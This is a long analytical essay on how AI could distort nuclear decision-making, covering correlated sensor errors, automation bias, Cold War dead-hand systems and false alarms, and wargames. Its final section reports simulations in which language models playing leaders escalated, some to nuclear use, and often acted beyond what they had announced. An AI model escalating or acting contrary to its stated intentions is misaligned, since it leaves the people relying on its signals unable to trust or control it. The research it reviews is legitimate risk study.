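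P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

A second sensor of the same quality, whose mistakes have unrelated causes, would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks but only about 10 of the 9,999 false alarms. If both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 99%. Dual phenomenology is based on this reasoning, since whatever causes an error in an infrared camera is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same moment.

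If one AI model processes the data from both sensors, that protection can disappear. The satellite and the radar still work on different physical principles, but the officer sees only the model's interpretation of their data. If a flaw makes the model misread both in the same way, the second sensor will appear to confirm every false alarm. The chance of a real attack then stays at 9%, even though the screen shows that two sensors agree.

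This matters even if the sensors share only some of their errors. The table shows what happens if some proportion of the first sensor's false alarms also affect the second and the rest are independent.

| False alarms that affect both sensors | False alarms confirmed, out of 9,999 | Chance that a confirmed attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 99% |
| 1% | 110 | 90% |
| 10% | 1,009 | 49% |
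| 50% | 5,004 | 16% |
| All | 9,999 | 9% |

If just one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, a warning that both confirm is about as likely to be false as real. A president who had learned that two sensors mean near certainty would have no way of knowing that the odds were only about even.

AI can also mislead a president without affecting the sensors, by changing how likely an attack seems before any alarm. Suppose AI analysis of the enemy's movements wrongly persuades the president's advisers that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. After a single alarm, they would then put the chance at 91% instead of 9%. This supports Shanahan's concern about systems outside NC3, because an intelligence tool that nobody thinks of as nuclear could affect the decision as much as a warning satellite.

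### How readily trained people defer to a machine

A person might still catch the error. The best evidence on whether military personnel would comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

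Each participant had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. Participants did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which they had a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was obscured. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

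To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

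The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was not (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but that figure is probably too high. It would mean that distrust was a much bigger problem than blind trust, and that participants rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten, since the advice was right in only about half of the rounds. The count seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who kept it.

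Still, overruling a correct machine can be disastrous. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The experiment is encouraging about training, but a nuclear warning would be a harder test. The cadets could check the advice by looking at the aircraft, but a president could not check a warning by looking at the missile. The researchers left the harder rounds out of their measure because participants could not verify the answer in them. No lives depended on the cadets' decisions. The study also did not test whether a machine's failure to raise an alarm leads people to miss a danger.

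Training may not explain the whole gap either. In practice, the cadets scored 77% and the public scored 52%, about what they would get by guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for some of this, but the cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar.

Better machines could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A warning system good enough for a nuclear command to buy would give its operators few occasions to doubt it. The final decision also belongs to a politician, who has not had a cadet's training.

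Deference can also come from orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders who wrote them are at fault. Israel's Lavender program, which picked out suspected militants in Gaza, may be an example. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, repeats press claims that Israeli officers became a "rubber stamp" for it, though he says he cannot judge whether the claims are true. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept, which more attentive officers would not have changed.

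### Routes through conventional war

AI could also distort a nuclear decision during a war that begins without nuclear weapons. Conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, networks and missiles, an overlap specialists call entanglement. For example, American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with conventional or nuclear warheads.

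The Pentagon plans to link its conventional and nuclear command systems more closely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the strategy for JADC2, the network that Klare feared would carry battlefield data into the nuclear system. The strategy has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and AI is central to the second. Integrating NC3 is one of its five main lines of work. If that happens, a single misreading could reach both the general fighting a conventional war and the staff advising on nuclear options. It is unclear how soon that could happen. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, was still recommending that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments and measure progress.

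Ford, who once ran the State Department's arms control work, thinks AI in conventional war poses a greater nuclear risk than AI inside nuclear command. He even sees some logic in letting machines fight a nuclear war once an all-out exchange has begun and only speed matters. He worries more about the targets that AI helps to choose in a conventional war between two nuclear states, when leaders have to win the battle without making the other side feel that it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them. A program that plans strikes for military effect might recommend destroying a command post without taking into account that the enemy also uses it to control nuclear forces.

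Even when a person approves each target, they may not have time to check it properly. Ford cites a report that an operator using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, can sign off on 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At 80 an hour, the operator has 45 seconds for each target, which may be enough to confirm that a building is a radar station but probably not to find out whether the radar also warns of nuclear attack. Agahi cites a strike in the 2026 war with Iran as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them. American forces used AI to identify potential targets in that war, and the strike, on an elementary school in Minab, killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

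States have already hit sites close to nuclear forces with AI-assisted weapons. Kimball writes in an editorial that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure with such weapons during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Su and colleagues more cautiously report that India fired cruise missiles with AI-based guidance and that one strike hit Nur Khan, an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. That strike was dangerous even though the base is not itself a command centre.

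In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists air and space attacks, including drone attacks, among the conditions for nuclear use, yet Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. So attacks on nuclear-related sites do not automatically lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow could not have mistaken its drones for the start of a disarming nuclear strike. If the United States had destroyed the same radars, Moscow would have had much more reason to fear such a strike.

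A cyberattack could set off a nuclear crisis without a missile being launched. In SIPRI's example, a state uses AI to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Su and colleagues cite a dialogue in which American and Chinese experts identified similar dangers, including spying on nuclear command networks and attacks by third parties who want to provoke a war. A state that finds an intruder in its command network may not be able to tell whether the intruder is there to read messages or to block them.

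AI also gives attackers a new target. Someone who wanted to fake a missile launch would once have had to deceive a satellite and a radar separately. If one model interprets the data from both, corrupting its training data might be enough. Shanahan adds that attackers could fake recordings of leaders' statements, or tailor false information to the indicators that intelligence services watch. According to Singer, American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

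Kimball goes further, warning that if conventional and nuclear forces share a network, misconfigured software for the conventional forces could cause accidental nuclear use. Crews need codes to unlock and fire the weapons, so this is much less likely than a leader misreading what an attack means.

### Whether AI changes anything

Sceptics reply that no president has ever seen the raw data, and that officers have always assessed the warning, written the options and recommended one. They argue that if choosing among other people's options based on their summaries is control in name only, presidents have had little more than that for decades. SIPRI acknowledges that automation bias is also an old problem for armed forces.

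Ford therefore argues for comparing AI advice with the advice a president would get today. The prepared options are limited, and planners could hardly revise them in a few minutes. A president who wanted to spare certain targets near a city might have to accept a prepared plan unchanged or reject it. AI could modify the plan and estimate the deaths it would cause in time for the president to choose it. Ford concludes that this could leave more room for moral judgement than the present system. Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control in some settings.

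Peters (2026) argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the Pentagon should use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. Doing this in peacetime would avoid the worst problem with AI advice in a crisis, which is that staff lack time to check and dispute the results.

Ford makes the right comparison, and he may well be correct about option generation. A president with seven minutes to decide is better off with better options, provided that waiting is one of them. But more options take longer to read, and a plan that a computer has just written has not had the months of human review that a prepared plan gets.

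Singer replies that political leaders are too sure of themselves to follow a machine against their own judgement. This is less convincing, because it covers only cases in which leaders disagree with the machine. If AI has already shaped the warning, intelligence and advice a leader receives, a confident leader may reach the machine's conclusion and regard it as their own.

AI's biggest effect is to make the president's sources less independent. Human advisers share prejudices and sometimes bad data, but a satellite analyst, a radar operator and an intelligence officer make at least some of their mistakes separately. If all three rely on the same model, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and the president may not realize it. A president can also ask a general why he believes something and who told him. Questioning a model this way is harder, and it is impossible if the president doesn't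 know that AI wrote part of the briefing.

This matters most under launch on warning, when a president has to act on processed information alone.

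## What nuclear states did when they could automate

The Cold War is the best available test of the competition argument. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared a surprise attack, and by the 1980s either could have built an automatic launch system without AI. A "dead hand" system only has to detect nuclear explosions, detect a loss of contact with headquarters, and send a stored order, and engineers could already build machines that did each of these things.

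### How Perimeter worked

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like a routine test. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) explained the test, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and run the system. The first missile relayed a launch order by radio to a silo in Kazakhstan as it flew, and the second missile took off in response.

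This was Perimeter. The fullest public description of it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped build it, in an interview with Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. By his account it came into service in 1985 and worked like this:

1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on. Until then it lies mostly dormant.
2. Sensors that measure ground tremors, radiation and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
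3. If they find any, the system checks whether it can still reach the war room of the General Staff, the military high command. If it can, and there are no more signs of attack for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down.
4. If the line is dead, the system transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker.
5. The people in the bunker decide whether to launch.
6. Command missiles take off from hardened silos and radio launch orders to the nuclear missiles that have survived.

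After the fifth step, people have very little left to do. Blair wrote that the radio orders included the unlock codes and could fire missiles without action by local crews.

Perimeter was also meant to reduce the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch on an ambiguous warning. In late 1983 the United States began to base accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners thought they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. Without Perimeter, a leader might feel forced to launch in that time. With it, he could switch the system on and wait, and nothing would happen if the warning proved false. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

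Perimeter is a poor precedent for an American dead hand that would fire on warning, because it would fire only after nuclear explosions, which are much easier to confirm than distant launches.

### Whether a person had to approve the launch

Former Soviet officials contradict one another about the fifth step. John Hines, who interviewed many of them for a Pentagon contractor, heard two incompatible accounts within a year.

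In December 1992 Hines interviewed Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the Soviet missile force's control systems. According to Hines and Mishulovich's *Summary of Interview*, Korobushin said that a system called Dead Hand was in place and would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders were dead. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger it, without anyone pushing a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin answered that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis.

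Nine months later Hines asked Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, about the system. According to the National Security Archive's *Interview with Viktor M Surikov*, Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". Surikov said Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, who had earlier told Hines that the system existed.

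Other witnesses also disagree about whether the Soviet Union deployed an automatic system. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes General Andrian Danilevich, who said the military had explored automatic systems but "considered them too dangerous and unreliable and halted their development". Several other people Hines's team interviewed said the Soviet Union had deployed the automatic trigger, for use only in crises. Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985.

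The best evidence on whether the Soviet Union automated retaliation is an internal paper from 1985, quoted in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party department that oversaw military industry, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which he wanted to announce to the adversary. He was writing to colleagues who could check what he wrote, and he is unlikely to have asked for a system the country already had. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, concludes that the Soviet Union never built one and that Perimeter was only a way to transmit orders.

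Some of the confusion about Dead Hand comes from the word "automatic". RAND describes it as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. That description also fits a system in which officers in a bunker decide whether to launch.

It is less clear how much choice the officers had. Yarynich stressed that they "can" launch, which implies that they could refuse. Blair wrote that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", which sounds more like following a checklist. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers it unknown how much freedom the crew had, but thinks that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done alone in the bunker, with the sensors triggered and his country apparently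 destroyed, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

### What Russians have said about it since

Russian officials have said little about Perimeter's present state. Yarynich believed in 2009 that Russia was continually upgrading it. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a blog post, translates a Russian news agency's headline, apparently from 2018, as saying that the system "has been modernized". The story covered an interview with Viktor Yesin, who had been the missile force's chief of staff in the 1990s and no longer spoke for it. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that in November 2020 Vladimir Putin told officials to keep improving nuclear command and control systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be ...".

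None of these statements shows whether officers must still approve a launch. A modernised Perimeter might keep its crew and only have better radios, or might operate without a crew.

### What the United States did instead

American planners also feared a decapitation strike. They dealt with it mainly by giving more people the authority to respond and making sure some of them would survive.

President Eisenhower began pre-delegating nuclear authority in the mid-1950s, at first only for air defence. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how secret instructions later extended this authority to a few top commanders. They included the heads of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If these commanders could not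 reach the president, they could use nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. The authority lasted only until they could reach him or his successor.

The instructions to SAC's commander, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, are still heavily redacted. One surviving passage covers a case in which a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred" and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, cannot be reached. Perimeter checked for almost the same two conditions, but the American instructions relied on a general to check them.

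Burr points out that the pre-delegation instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. A commander in Europe could therefore have started a nuclear war in reply to a Soviet tank offensive, a danger that Perimeter did not carry. Eisenhower worried about this and repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Documents that the government released in 1998 suggest that Kennedy and Johnson continued pre-delegation, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cites sources who said that parts of it still existed then.

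From 1961 to 1990, the United States always had a command plane in the air, codenamed Looking Glass, so that someone with launch authority would survive an attack. Its crew could contact the missile silos and give the launch order if the command posts on the ground were destroyed. Thompson calls it the American equivalent of Perimeter, with the useful difference that the United States told the Soviet Union about it. Soviet leaders therefore knew that destroying Washington and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command would not prevent retaliation.

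The United States also had command missiles, the Emergency Rocket Communications System. If communication lines were broken, the missiles could carry an order from a surviving commander to the forces, but someone had to give the order first. The country had seismic and radiation sensors that could detect nuclear explosions, but it never connected them to the rockets to make a dead hand. Thompson attributes this to fear of accidents.

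Locks on weapons are a less obvious alternative to machine authority. A leader who distrusts his officers has less need of a machine if the weapons need a code to work, because he can leave them with crews far from the capital and send the code with the order. The early American locks may have given presidents less control than this suggests. Thompson reports that SAC, irritated by the requirement, set all its codes to strings of zeros, and that the Pentagon did not find out until 1977. Blair wrote in 1993 that the American and Russian militaries both held every code they needed for an all-out attack.

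### The false alarms

The warning systems of both countries reported attacks that were not happening. Four of these alarms are well documented.

| Date | What the screens showed | What people did | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | Sent up ten fighters and the president's command plane, without him; put missile crews on the highest alert | Satellites showed no launches |
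| 3 June 1980 | 2 submarine missiles, then 200, and later 220 ICBMs | Started bomber engines; sent up a command plane in the Pacific | Satellites and radars showed no launches |
| 6 June 1980 | About 2,000 ICBMs | Started bomber engines again | Satellites and radars showed no launches |
| 26 September 1983 | One American launch, then several | Petrov reported a false alarm | Operators could not see any missiles in the satellite image |

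The 1979 alarm came from software simulating a Soviet attack that had somehow got into NORAD's live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that six minutes passed before satellite data failed to confirm the attack. In a well-known story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was a minute away from waking Carter that night when he learned that the alarm was false. Notes by his military assistant, published in 2020, raise doubts about his account of the call.

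In June 1980, a failing computer chip that cost less than 50 cents caused a false missile warning. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of missiles it had detected, normally 000, partly to check that the lines were working. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the false alarm of 3 June 1980 almost minute by minute, and its account suggests that the people involved did not handle it especially well. SAC's screen showed the first two missiles at 2:25 a.m., and two minutes later its duty officer ordered the bomber crews to their planes. At 2:28 NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, which should have ended the alert. But the Pentagon's command centre called a conference at 2:39, after its own screen had begun to show missiles, and at 2:49 upgraded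 it to a level that could bring in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Pacific command plane took off two minutes later. The alert ended at 2:58.

Officers at SAC and the Pentagon also had screens with data straight from some of the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. A Senate report said the conference was upgraded to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous and thinks the officers gave too much weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists told them to respond to it. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, SAC sent its crews to their planes again. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".

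Still, nobody came close to launching a missile, and every step the officers took was reversible. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that more false alerts were likely but that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable action. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that officers might have sent up the bombers, or done worse, if a Soviet missile test or a political crisis had coincided with one of these alarms.

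### How close 1983 came to war

In 1983, Soviet early-warning software misread a satellite signal in difficult lighting and reported several American launches. Stanislav Petrov's crew found no fault in the equipment, but they could not see any missiles in the satellite picture. Petrov thought the attack was too small to be real and knew the system was new and prone to errors, so he reported a false alarm.

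He was right, but he probably did not prevent a nuclear war. The computer had apparently already sent the alarm up to the General Staff, and Podvig thinks that higher-level officers would have recognised it as false. If they had not, they would at most have sent a "preliminary command", which prepared the forces to receive a launch order. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

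Korobushin disagreed about the procedure. He told Hines that his main objective had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack, and that a decision could reach every launch site from Moscow in 13 seconds. But he also said the military did not treat a satellite warning as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Even if Korobushin was right, a warning from Petrov's satellites could not have started a war unless radar confirmed it.

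### What the alarms reveal about human judgement

In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors were working properly, and the faults were in the computers and messages between the sensors and the screens. A machine that took its data directly from the satellites and radars would also have found no attack, and would have done so sooner than the Pentagon did on 3 June 1980. Neither case therefore shows that people are better than machines at recognising a false alarm. A second source of information protected the country both times, and an AI model that merges all the data could take that source away.

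The 1983 case is better evidence for human judgement, because a person correctly read sensor data that the software had misread. Podvig describes another such case from the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile force an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the staff at the others worked out that the order was a mistake.

Those officers knew their equipment was bad, an advantage that operators of a modern system might lack. Podvig lists the equipment's poor reliability among the things that reduced the danger.

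The alarms are also limited as evidence because none of them came during a war, when an attack would have seemed much more plausible. They show people declining to act on a false warning, but a dead hand is attractive because of doubt about whether people would carry out a retaliatory order after a real attack, which the alarms did not test.

These alarms would not have set off a dead hand like Perimeter, even if it had been fully automatic and switched on, because nothing had exploded. An automatic system that acted on warnings would have been far more dangerous.

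### Poseidon

Russia has gone further with autonomy in one delivery system. Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that O'Brien thought had changed little, has no crew and must steer itself across an ocean, largely out of radio contact. But people still decide whether to launch it, and an ICBM also guides itself after launch, so Poseidon's autonomy does not by itself mean that Russia has delegated the decision to launch.

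The main difference is that the torpedo operates on its own for much longer. An ICBM arrives in half an hour, but a torpedo moving at 100 kilometres an hour would take two and a half days to cover 6,000 kilometres. The war could end in that time, and it might be impossible to signal the torpedo. It could also break down or get caught on something, leaving a warhead and a reactor adrift.

Poseidon would become a case of delegation if Russia sent armed torpedoes to wait at sea with instructions to attack if they lost contact with Moscow. The torpedo's software would then decide whether contact was lost because Moscow had been destroyed or because a transmitter had failed. There is no public evidence that Russia plans this, but a government willing to leave a nuclear warhead under a machine's control for days is clearly not opposed to autonomy in general.

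### Two ways to read the record

One reading is that both states were under extreme pressure to automate launch and decided not to. Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Central Committee's defence department, told Hines that his colleagues considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. If Surikov is right, the Soviet Union had a finished design for an automatic trigger around then, and its top general rejected it. The United States had most of the parts needed to automate launch but did not assemble them.

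The other reading is that the Soviet Union came close to full automation and stopped only because its machines were poor. Perimeter automated nearly everything except one decision by a few officers, who may have had little real freedom in making it. Two senior officials were willing to automate that decision too. Danilevich complained that the automatic systems were "unreliable", but better technology could fix that.

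Any surviving papers on Akhromeev's refusal would help to decide between these readings. They would favour the first if they showed he thought no machine should ever start a nuclear war, and the second if he only feared that an earthquake might fool the sensors. It would also help to know whether Perimeter still requires officers to approve a launch. Russia has had forty years to improve the sensors and computers, so if officers are still required, poor machines are probably not the reason. If Russia has removed the officers, the restraint of the 1980s was only temporary.

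Current evidence somewhat favours the first reading. Poor technology is a good explanation for why states would not trust a machine to recognise an attack from satellite data, but a weaker one for why they would not trust a dead hand, which has the easier task of detecting nuclear explosions on the state's own territory. AI would add less to that task than to almost any other in NC3.

The Cold War tested only part of the competition argument, though. Competition led both countries to let people other than the top leader start a nuclear war. But the argument also predicts that a state will automate when it sees its rival do so, and the United States never faced that choice because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, even from its own arms negotiators. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it.

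## What wargames, surveys and simulations with AI models show

Real events haven't tested much of the competition argument, so researchers study hypothetical crises. In wargames, people lead an imaginary country, and in surveys, they say how they would respond to an imaginary threat. Since 2024, some researchers have also run simulations in which language models take the place of leaders.

### Players who feared losing their command network

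*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a crisis game in which 580 players worked in groups as the leaders of a fictional nuclear-armed state. The researchers varied whether a group learned that its own NC3 was vulnerable to cyberattack and whether it had a cyber weapon that could get into the enemy's NC3.

Schneider and her co-authors found that groups with a vulnerable network felt no immediate pressure to fire first while they still could, but the vulnerability did encourage them to pre-delegate or automate launch. The researchers considered the cyber weapon a greater danger, because groups that were overconfident in it attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

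The game supports one part of the competition argument, that fear of losing command pushes people towards retaliation without a new order. It is weaker evidence that they would automate retaliation, because the researchers' conclusion groups automation with pre-delegation. Automating was also unusually easy for the players, who did not have to build the system or live with the risk of an accident.

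The cyber weapon result is more relevant to AI-enabled nuclear use. If AI helps states find flaws in each other's warning systems, as Pimpale expects, leaders may put too much trust in cyberattacks on those systems and attack an enemy's nuclear forces during a conventional war.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that much of a wargame's value lies in how and why players reach their decisions, which is why organisers question them afterwards. It is sensible to treat this game the same way, because the share of groups that automate in an invented crisis is weak evidence of how many governments would, but a real government could automate for the same reason.

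### Whether an automated threat makes people back down

In *Delegating Destruction*, the published version of their 2025 paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable to the kind of people it would be aimed at.

Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other he has announced that an AI system will launch automatically. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

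Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, which measures credibility. They also said whether they would support crossing it, which measures effectiveness. The table compares the automated threat with the ordinary one.

| | British public, 2023 | British public, 2024 | Members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
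| Nuclear use seemed likelier | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, 39% for both threats |
| Less support for crossing the line | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental use seemed likelier | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

In the 2023 sample, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9% under the ordinary one. But under both threats, between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it.

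For the 2024 public sample, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the earlier statement that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs are the most interesting group because they are closest to the people who would decide. They found the automated threat no more believable than the ordinary one, yet fewer of them were willing to defy it. The difference was only nine percentage points, or about ten of the 117 MPs. It also doesn't fit the theory, in which automation is meant to frighten people by making nuclear use seem more likely.

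Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters if they could cite an unprecedented machine. A third possibility is that the MPs guessed the difference was meant to matter, since each of them saw both versions while each member of the public saw only one. But MPs trying to give the expected answer would probably have raised their estimates of nuclear use too.

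The two versions of the paper measure backlash against different baselines. In the 2025 preprint, Schwartz and Horowitz compared the automated threat with a vague one that did not mention nuclear use. In response to the automated threat, the public saw Russia as more dangerous and was more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. In the published article, they compared it with an equally explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control and found no significant difference on any of the three measures. The explicit nuclear threat therefore probably alarmed people more than the automation did. They add that alarm was already so high that it had little room to rise.

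The public's fear of accidents might discourage a government from building such a system, but an aggressor might welcome that fear, because a target that fears an accident has another reason to give in. The MPs did not share the fear. Schwartz and Horowitz think this may mean leaders would hesitate less over automation than some people expect.

These experiments measure what an aggressor might gain by automating alone. The gain was modest, even though respondents had an assurance from their own intelligence agencies that the system was switched on, which a real government would struggle to prove. Respondents who read the automated version also learned that the system would react to a missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Some may have thought nuclear use more likely because this trigger sounded easier to set off, and not because a machine was in charge. The researchers did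 not ask anyone whether they would build such a system, but they conclude that the MPs' answers on credibility suggest "somewhat limited" incentives to automate.

### Language models as national leaders

A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes one of the 2024 studies that began this line of research. All five language models in the study escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a game about a US-China crisis.

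In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), a study that made headlines. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, not the numbers that the software used for scoring.

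The models' actions often differed from what they had announced. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. When it chose options in the middle of the scale, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. A government using such a model to negotiate or signal in a crisis would need to know this, whatever it thought of the nuclear results.

### What the 95% figure means

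Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* and similar reports gave many readers the impression that AI nearly always chooses nuclear war. King's College London's own press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), has a milder headline but also quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use. Payne's paper gives 95% for both. The ten nuclear options make the difference between signalling and tactical use clearer.

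| Score | Option | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | Nuclear signalling | Announces that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 | Nuclear posturing | Moves tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 250 | Nuclear demonstration | Sets off a weapon as a test or in a remote place |
| 350 | Nuclear threat | Targets the opponent's forces and demands withdrawal |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | Strikes a military target |
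| 575 | Escalatory nuclear action | Strikes a military base in the opponent's homeland |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Makes several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | Targets major cities and demands surrender |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning | Prepares a strategic strike and offers a last chance |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Strikes the capital and population centres |

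Both sides reached at least 125 in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Payne calls this mutual nuclear signalling, and the lowest form of it is only an announcement. In 95% of games, at least one side reached 450 or higher, which he calls tactical use. But that range includes 850 and 950, which are threats, so a game could count as nuclear use even if nobody had struck anything. Payne reports three cases in which a side threatened a strategic strike before anyone had crossed the 450 line, so the number of games with a real strike may be a little lower than 20. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond 125.

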